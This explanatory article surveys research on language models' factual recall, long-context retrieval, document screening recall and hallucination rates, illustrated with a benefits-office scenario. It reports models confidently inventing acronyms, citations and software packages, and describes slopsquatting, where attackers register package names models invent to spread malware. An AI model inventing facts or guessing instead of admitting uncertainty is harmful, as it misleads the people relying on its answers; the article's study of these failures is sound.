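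One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test encoding, meaning whether the model has stored the fact, the researchers gave it the original article up to the point where Paterson's name appears. The model had to complete the sentence in one version and answer a question placed after the same text in another. To test knowledge, they asked questions without the article. The direct question was which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians, and the reverse question was which band Paterson formed with them. Each had two phrasings, one close to Wikipedia's and one more conversational. The other four questions were multiple-choice versions of these.

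Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. A model counted as encoding a fact if it passed either of the two encoding questions, but as knowing it only if it passed all four knowledge questions. Strict accuracy similarly requires a right answer in every wording. The models answered the knowledge questions both with and without "thinking", or reasoning before the answer. Based on the results, facts fall into five profiles, shown here as percentages for four of the models.

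| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

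The leading models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. But without thinking, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them, according to the paper's introduction (26 and 34% in its results table). GPT-5.2, though newer, encoded and recalled fewer facts than GPT-5.

Model size mainly affected how well the models stored facts. Between the smallest and largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, failures to store a fact fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

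Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but not directly recalled, at least in models trained to think. It recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve stored facts, and helps less with inferring the answer from other facts. This is plausible, since these facts need no chain of deductions. But they acknowledge that a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

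Thinking also made these models more consistent across the eight attempts. The Gemma models had no such training. When prompted to reason step by step, they more often got at least one attempt right but less often got nearly all of them right. Faghih and colleagues had similarly found that reasoning often made small Qwen models less stable on obscure facts.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

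Recall failures were most common for facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Researchers had often attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of storage capacity, which still seems right for small models but not for Gemini 3 Pro.

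Reversed questions were also harder. Earlier work had described a "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't get from B back to A. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. With thinking, this gap shrank from 9 points to 2. But in multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models could recognize the right answer, so they must have encoded the association in both directions.

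A benefits clerk could run into both problems at once. A model might correctly state the conditions of a rarely used exemption when she names it, but fail to name the exemption when she describes a claimant who meets those conditions, which is the form most claimants' questions take.

### What answers can reveal about storage

Calderon and colleagues infer storage entirely from behaviour, since the developers of most leading models don't let outsiders inspect the parameters. Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge follows from how they define the two. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would count as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but not negligible. By the four-question standard, GPT-5 knew about 65% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 83% if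 only the direct questions count. A clerk who asks only direct questions would therefore meet about half as many failures as the four-question standard implies.

The encoding test can err in both directions. The article's opening, typically about 100 words, narrows down the possible answers, so a model might infer a name it never stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by rejecting answers that were easy to guess. The test may also miss a stored fact that neither encoding question brings out, which could explain some cases of "inference without encoding". The main results held with a different pass mark. Even when a model had to be right more than 99% of the time, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

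The 95 to 98% also applies only to Wikipedia facts, which the researchers chose because models had probably seen them, so it is weak evidence about a local office's own rules.

The study found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons. These tests compared overall success rates, which can stay the same even when individual answers change, so the result may not contradict the evidence on paraphrase.

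### Facts in a long document

If the regulations are attached, the model doesn't have to rely on memory, but it does have to find the right passage. The usual test of this is the "needle in a haystack", in which a tester hides a fact in a long text and asks the model about it. Early studies reported that models found facts near the beginning and end more often than facts in between, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Google's *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found no such effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash for simple factual questions, even when the text nearly filled the model's context window (the most text it can take in).

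Some other models did worse. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts about fictional characters in Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, so that a model could not answer from memory. They tried ten text lengths and ten positions for the facts. For each combination they asked 30 questions, which tested recall of stated facts, inference from them and resistance to making things up. They also repeated the tests with an instruction to admit when the answer was not in the text. The table shows how often four models, all since superseded, correctly reproduced a stated fact.

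| Model | Longest text, in tokens | Average over all lengths | At the longest | At the longest, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68% | 67% |

The position of the facts mattered for the two weaker models. GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through, and Claude Haiku 4.5 drew the right inference only about half the time when they were near the middle. Context window size was a poor predictor of performance, since the models with the largest and the smallest windows did best.

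The instruction made GPT-5 mini much less likely to invent an answer. At the longest length, its score for avoiding fabrication rose from 73% to 90%. But the model also denied knowing facts that were in the text, so its recall fell by 17 points. The other three models barely changed. An office that adds "don't make anything up" to its prompt should therefore measure recall again.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through a text of maximum length. GPT-5 mini found all ten when most were near the two ends and none when they clustered around the middle. The researchers report this difference as overwhelmingly significant, but their calculation treats ten questions about one text as ten independent trials. Each arrangement was tested on only one text, so the result justifies further testing but little else.

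Simple needle tests have become too easy for the best commercial models, which score near the maximum at 512,000 tokens, according to *LEAPS* (2026). The open-weight gpt-oss-120b, however, fell from 88.2% at 8,000 tokens to 52.6% at 128,000. Even strong models still struggle with harder tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models on texts of 128,000 tokens or more. They often did well on the basic versions of its tasks, but every model's performance dropped sharply as the tasks became more difficult.

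### Different words and similar documents

A needle test is easy partly because the question and the hidden sentence usually share words. The NoLiMa benchmark removes that overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text includes the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with the city.

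*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives results for two small open models. When the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on an ordinary question-answering task and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. Qwen3-4B's NoLiMa score fell from 30.6% to 4.0% over the same range. Much larger models presumably do better, but the benefits office could realistically face this problem, because a claimant who writes that she looks after her mother needs the paragraph on "persons providing substantial care", which uses different words.

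Irrelevant text lowers a model's accuracy more when it resembles the passage that contains the answer. *UNREAL* (2026) found that distracting passages picked by a search system lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did, and that the difference grew as more passages were added. Benefit regulations could cause the same problem because they contain many near-identical paragraphs, each about a different group of claimants.

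Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested this at a much larger scale by giving models up to 10,000 short documents, about a million tokens, and asking for the one that best answered a query. For each query, the full collection included 24 documents that looked relevant but weren't. MSA-4B, a model built for very long texts, had near-perfect scores on needle tests. On web search queries in this test, it picked the right document 93.8% of the time from 500 documents but only 16.0% of the time from 10,000. A conventional search method also fell to 20.2%, so much of the decline came from the difficulty of the collection rather than a weakness specific to language models.

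Gollapudi and colleagues trace the rest to what they call attention dilution. To produce each token, a model scores all the earlier tokens and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%. If the right document has 100 times the weight of any other, it gets half of the attention among 100 others but only about 1% among 10,000. In a small model the researchers trained, the right document's share at one stage of processing fell from 91% to 1% as the collection grew. Parts of the model still ranked that document first more often than the model named it. Adjusting the calculation for the size of the collection and limiting how many documents share the attention raised the success rate at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 20.0%.

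### Finding everything relevant

The clerk who wants every waiver needs all 40 files, so finding only the best match isn't enough. The closest well-studied task is screening for systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find all the studies on a question. They read thousands of titles and abstracts, discard what is clearly irrelevant and read the rest in full. Wrongly excluding a paper is the worse mistake because the paper is usually never recovered, whereas wrongly including one only adds some reading at the next stage.

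Reviewers therefore want high recall even if precision is lower. *SESR-Eval* (2025) suggests that a useful model should reach a recall above 95% with a precision of around 50%. In the office's example, the model would return a list of about 76 files that includes at least 38 of the 40 waivers.

In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) tested 15 models on 1,726 papers from 24 published reviews. Each model received a paper's title and abstract with the review's criteria, and the researchers compared its decision with that of the original reviewers. No model came near 95% recall, the share of relevant papers correctly included. The eight newer models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a recall of 33 to 48% and overall missed 59% of the relevant papers. The seven older models missed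 49%.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy (85% of its decisions were correct) and the highest precision (75%), but it found only 38% of the relevant papers. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was 80% accurate and found 64% of them, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have meant missing more relevant papers.

These figures probably understate what the models can do. Most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, and some criteria, such as the year of publication, can't be judged from an abstract. Results varied more between reviews than between models. In tests on the full set of 34,528 papers, the share of relevant papers missed ranged from 18% to 85% across reviews.

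Other studies have obtained much higher recall from older models by prioritizing it. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* repeatedly revised its prompts to increase recall. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 then found 90 to 100% of the eligible studies in each of five medical reviews, and reduced the number of abstracts people had to read by 62 to 97%. Qwen 2.5 found 77 to 89%. Each review had only 20 to 70 eligible studies, so missing one study in the smallest review lowered recall by 5 percentage points.

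A reviewer can also trade precision for recall after the model has scored the records. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a tool in which the model gives each record a probability of being relevant and the user sets the cut-off with a slider. A lower cut-off keeps more of the relevant records but leaves more records to read.

The metric used to choose prompts also affects recall. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* compared 515 prompts and found an average recall of 83.6% and an average precision of 18.5%. The prompts with the best F1 score, which weights recall and precision equally, had a recall of only 72.2%, so screening with them would have missed more of the relevant papers.

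Another option is to run two models and keep every paper that either accepts. Huotala and colleagues cite one such system that reached 99% recall with 27% precision. At those rates, the clerk would read about 150 files instead of 1,000 and could expect to find nearly all the waivers. But this only helps if the models miss different papers, and the models in their own study mostly agreed, perhaps because they share so much training data.

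### Why omissions are hard to notice

Omissions are harder for readers to catch than false statements, which they can doubt and look up. Suppose a model tells a claimant that she will lose her payment if she works more than a certain number of hours, but leaves out an exemption for carers. Every sentence in the answer may be true, and she would need to know about the exemption already to notice that it is missing.

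The same asymmetry makes omissions slow to find. The clerk can identify the 20 wrong files among the 50 the model returned by reading those 50, but to find the ten it missed, she has to read the other 950. Huotala and colleagues cite 89 seconds as the time a person takes to screen one abstract. If a case file took as long, checking the returned files would take an hour and a quarter. Checking for omissions would take more than 23 hours, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

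Even researchers who measure recall often don't know what they have missed. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), all four screening workflows discarded the same 209 of 1,131 records, and nobody read those 209 in full. A later run with GPT-5.4 retained 13 of them. A second look showed that 11 were clearly irrelevant, but two should have gone forward for a full reading. The four workflows' recall figures could not account for those two, because the researchers had counted a record as relevant only if at least one workflow had found it.

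Reading a random sample of the rejected files takes less time than reading them all, but it can easily falsely reassure the clerk when omissions are rare. If she reads 100 of the 950, she has about a one in three chance of seeing none of the ten missing waivers.

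## Hallucination rates and why models guess

The clerk can check an invented statement because it is on the page, unlike an omission. But it is hard to say how many she should expect, because published hallucination rates divide the number of errors by different totals. Suppose the benefits office asks a model 100 questions. The model answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Each of its 80 answers makes five separate claims, and each wrong answer contains one false claim.

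| Errors as a share of | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| All claims made | 20 / 400 | 5% |
| All questions asked | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| All answers given | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| All questions not answered correctly | 20 / 40 | 50% |

All four rates are correct, so one supplier could advertise 5% while a competitor quoted 50% for the same set of answers. The clerk needs the 25% because she has to decide whether to pass on the answer on her screen. The 50% measures how often the model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer.

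### Software packages that do not exist

Hallucinations are easy to count in code because programmers download packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, by name from public registries, where anyone can check whether a package exists. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked each of five models about 40,000 programming questions and checked the package names in their responses against the Python and JavaScript registries. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

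| Model | Invented, per package mentioned | Responses with an invented package | Refusals | Responses with an invented package, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

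Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate per package mentioned but the lowest per response. Its per-response rate is lower because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and a refusal can't contain an invented package. When the refusals are excluded, it ranks third per response.

Counting errors takes as much care as choosing the denominator. Churilov's current rates are about a fifth lower than those in earlier versions of the study, mainly because some names counted as invented were correct. In Python, the name a programmer writes to use a package can differ from its name in the registry. Other packages were real but too new for the 2025 lists Churilov first used. Churilov now counts a name as absent only if two separate methods both fail to find it on two occasions at least 12 hours apart.

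The best of the five newer models only matches the best model in an earlier study, which put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024. That study found average hallucination rates per mention of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and its best model had a rate of 3.59%. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 has since caught up with its commercial rivals. Agents that can look up a name before using it should do much better, but Churilov did not test them.

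Most invented names are harmless because the download fails. But an attacker could register malicious software under a name that models tend to invent, a trick known as slopsquatting. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single registration could reach users of several companies' models. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. An error rate of 2 or 3% per response therefore combines many failed downloads with a few potential break-ins.

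### Knowledge and guessing on AA-Omniscience

The 50% in the office's example follows the definition used in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business and other fields. Each response counts as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted, and the test reports two measures besides accuracy:

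hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

net score = correct − incorrect, each as a percentage of all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines everything gets 0. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The 22-point difference is the share of questions it gets wrong. It fails to answer 32% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%.

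Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is its percentage of correct answers and w its percentage of wrong ones, then c − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − c). The model therefore answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 10% | 37% |
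| Hallucination rate as the test defines it | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 24% | 7% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. That may be true for a researcher who wants leads and will check each of them, but it is unlikely for a claimant who could turn down a job because of what the clerk tells her.

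The hallucination rate doesn't measure how often a model lacks the right answer. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard lists MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model can achieve that by declining to answer nearly every question. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it can't be above 46, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

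The rate can also rise when a model gets better. Suppose the office's model learns the answers to 10 of the 20 questions it had declined. It now gets 70 right and still only 20 wrong, but its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 67%, because the 20 errors are now divided by the 30 questions it didn't get right instead of 40. This accounts for part of a change that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September for Claude Fable 5.1, again on the first version. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. Right answers also rose by 1.8 points, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so the net score did not change.

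Readers can easily mistake the denominator of a hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those can't both be shares of the total, because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions, which fits its published net score of 13.

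Scores on the first version of the AA-Omniscience test rose quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the test that November, reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones and that the best scored only slightly above 0. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. In October 2026, version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The change lowered most models' net scores, though Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 43 to 46.

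Developers do not seem to have achieved this by training on the questions that Artificial Analysis published. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The overall score can still mislead a buyer with a narrow use. At the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so the law results would have been more useful to the benefits office.

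### Why training on true text still produces errors

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None said that it didn't know. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this example to introduce their explanation of why training produces errors and why later training fails to remove them. They first set out this two-part explanation in the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

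The first part compares writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (V) and some erroneous (E). Build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge in this test: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

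error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from comparing probabilities. Each erroneous statement has a 1/(2|E|) chance of being the next item in the test. If the judge wrongly accepts it, the model must give it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The judge can also wrongly reject valid statements. In that case the model gives those statements too little probability, and most of the missing probability goes to errors.

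The two subtracted terms are often small. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it would accept and their share of the training text. Ordinary next-word training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

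A model will make errors when it generates text on subjects where it can't distinguish true statements from false ones. For example, a stranger's date of birth can't be worked out from other facts about her, so it has to be in the model's training data.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model won't have seen the fact it needs. Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. If so many people appear just once, many others probably don't appear at all. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next mention will be of someone new. Under idealised conditions, a model that has only had next-word training will therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in its training text was right. It rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because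 the training text repeats each one many times.

This does not prove that a finished assistant has to hallucinate. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood. It would imitate its training text poorly, so its δ would be large and the inequality would allow an error rate of zero. Later training can move a model in that direction by teaching it to decline to answer more often than happens in its training text.

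Models also make errors about facts that appear more than once in training text. They have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real references usually occur many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models represent such facts poorly, just as models that read text in tokens are bad at counting letters. Calderon and colleagues found that even leading models also make errors because they fail to recall facts they have stored.

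### Why models keep guessing

After next-word training, developers train the model further to make it helpful and accurate, and several methods reduce hallucinations. The second part of the explanation is that the usual way of scoring models counteracts those methods. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know."

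On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Faghih and colleagues used, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declines far more often and makes many fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so grading on accuracy alone favours o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for declining. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

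This account of the incentive is convincing, but it is weaker on what developers do, because it doesn't show that any company rejected a more cautious model over its benchmark scores. At least one prominent ranking also now penalizes guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's overall index and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%.

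That combination is also flawed, because a model can answer more questions correctly, make no new errors, and still get practically the same score. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it currently declines. Its accuracy would rise by a point, adding 0.10 to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from about 69% to 71%, because the same wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and this would subtract about 0.11.

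The net score avoids this problem by subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. How large the penalty should be depends on how sure a model ought to be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, a tester therefore sets L / (1 + L) = t, which gives

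L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. Suppose the office's model is 80% sure that a claimant will keep her housing payment. With a penalty of 1, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, so the model should answer. With a penalty of 9, answering loses 1 point on average (0.8 − 1.8 = −1), so the model should decline.

AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so it rewards any answer that is more likely right than wrong. That seems too lenient for advice about someone's income. With a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.1's answers would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon's about 45. But this comparison is slightly unfair, since either model might have declined to answer more often if it had been told about the larger penalty.

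### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, in which the prompt states how the test scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A model can then guess when wrong answers lose no points and abstain when they lose many, as students do in exams. Testers can convert existing benchmarks by adding a sentence to each question.

The paper tested whether this would change which methods look good by applying a simple safeguard against hallucination to all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. A model answers each question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With no stated rubric, the safeguard removed many wrong answers and some right ones. The figures for wrong answers in this table are calculated from the published scores.

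| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard | Net score with a stated penalty of 1, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 14 → 17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. With GPT-5, for instance, it would have removed 7 right answers per 100 while preventing 30 wrong ones. When the prompt stated a penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score.

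The experiment supports penalising errors more strongly than it supports stating the penalty. The safeguard also raised every model's net score when the prompt contained nothing about scoring, with GPT-5's rising from 5 to 28. An unstated penalty would therefore have been enough to make the safeguard look worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues report that the safeguard also helped when they told the models that errors carried no penalty, but in that case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining, and accuracy rose by only 1 or 2 points.

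Stating the penalty helped the models without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Models also declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. A model can only follow the rule if it can tell how likely it is to be right, which the next section covers.

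Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a model that does well when given a rubric could still misjudge an ordinary request. A test without a rubric can measure whether the model treats an error about a lift's weight limit as worse than one about an acronym, but someone has to decide how much worse. Their three grades also leave no room for hedged answers such as "I would guess". The benefits office could state a confidence threshold in its own prompt, but it would need to test the effect on recall, which fell for GPT-5 mini when Ebrahimzadeh and Salili gave it a similar instruction.

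### Long answers with citations

Short questions have become easy for models that can search the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong. The paper's own benchmark, HalluHard, is meant to be closer to how people use chatbots for serious work. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up after each of the first two answers. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims.

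To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues graded 100 conversations in each of the three fields with citations and sampled five claims from every answer. A judge model searched for each cited source and read it in full, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, they used all 200 conversations and counted a whole response as a hallucination if it contained any invented package, function or similar error. Two models with web search, both since superseded, had the best results.

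| Model | Law, per claim | Research, per claim | Medicine, per claim | Programming, per response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

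The average combines rates measured per claim, as in medicine, with rates measured per response, as in programming. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search has almost the same rate in both fields (29.2% in medicine and 29.0% in programming), but its medical answers are more likely to contain a fault if they make several claims. If faults are independent, a medical answer with five claims has an 82% chance of containing at least one, compared with 29% for a programming response.

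These rates also include true claims whose cited sources say something else, so they don't measure how often the models stated falsehoods. If the clerk's model states a savings limit correctly but cites the wrong regulation, HalluHard would count an error, though the claimant would get the right advice. That standard is reasonable for cited work, since a citation that doesn't support a claim can't be used to check it, but it helps explain why the rates are so high. Earlier tests of long answers, which used well-documented topics and did not depend on citations, put the GPT-5 models' hallucination rate at around 1%.

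Most of the remaining faults are claims that the cited source does not support. On research questions, web search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But even with web search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its creators required answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss this error. Fan and colleagues attribute the unsupported claims partly to the fact that many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

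The judge also makes mistakes. Two graduate students checked about 120 claims against their sources. The judge agreed with them on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the students agreed with each other on 92.5%. The judge's error rate of about 12% is large compared with a hallucination rate of 30%, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one hallucinates less than another.

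On the tasks with citations, models hallucinated more in later turns, partly because they built on their own mistakes. Depending on the model, 3 to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, probably because follow-up questions tended to be narrower, such as how to fix one function. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 45% with more reasoning.

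Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to find out when models decline to answer. They compared made-up artworks and research papers with real but obscure ones. The models declined more often when the item was made up and invented an answer more often when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves enough of a trace in the training text to prompt a guess. If so, tests that use invented people, like the one by Zheng and colleagues, make models look more cautious than they are. This matters in practice because staff at a benefits office, for example, are more likely to ask about a rarely used exemption than about one that doesn't exist.

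### Audits of assistants in use

Most of these tests put questions to a model directly, but the public uses finished products, which add web search and other software and change without notice. Journalists and fact-checkers have begun to audit those products. Voronoi, a site for data charts, reports that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases in tests across several languages by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. If each case is a whole answer, this figure is not comparable to a rate per claim, because one faulty sentence can be enough for the whole answer to count as a misrepresentation.

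In August 2026, two audits of how assistants handle false stories gave different impressions. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked about faked content and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated the misinformation, some even after the charity had published a correction. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) described a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, with questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these narratives and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

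The two findings are compatible, since chatbots that mostly get such stories right can still fail on some of them. Neither gives an error rate for everyday use, because both audits used questions about known falsehoods. The difference between chatbots and search summaries is more useful to the benefits office, because a clerk who reads the summary at the top of a search page may be relying on a less dependable product than the chatbot her office tested.

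An audit on a single day can also miss errors that come and go. Full Fact now runs a regular benchmark, and its first report is titled *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The audit followed five leading models for ten weeks and found persistent failures on civic facts that change over time, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026). Benefit rates and eligibility rules are such facts, so an office that tests its assistant in March would need to test it again when the new rates take effect in April.

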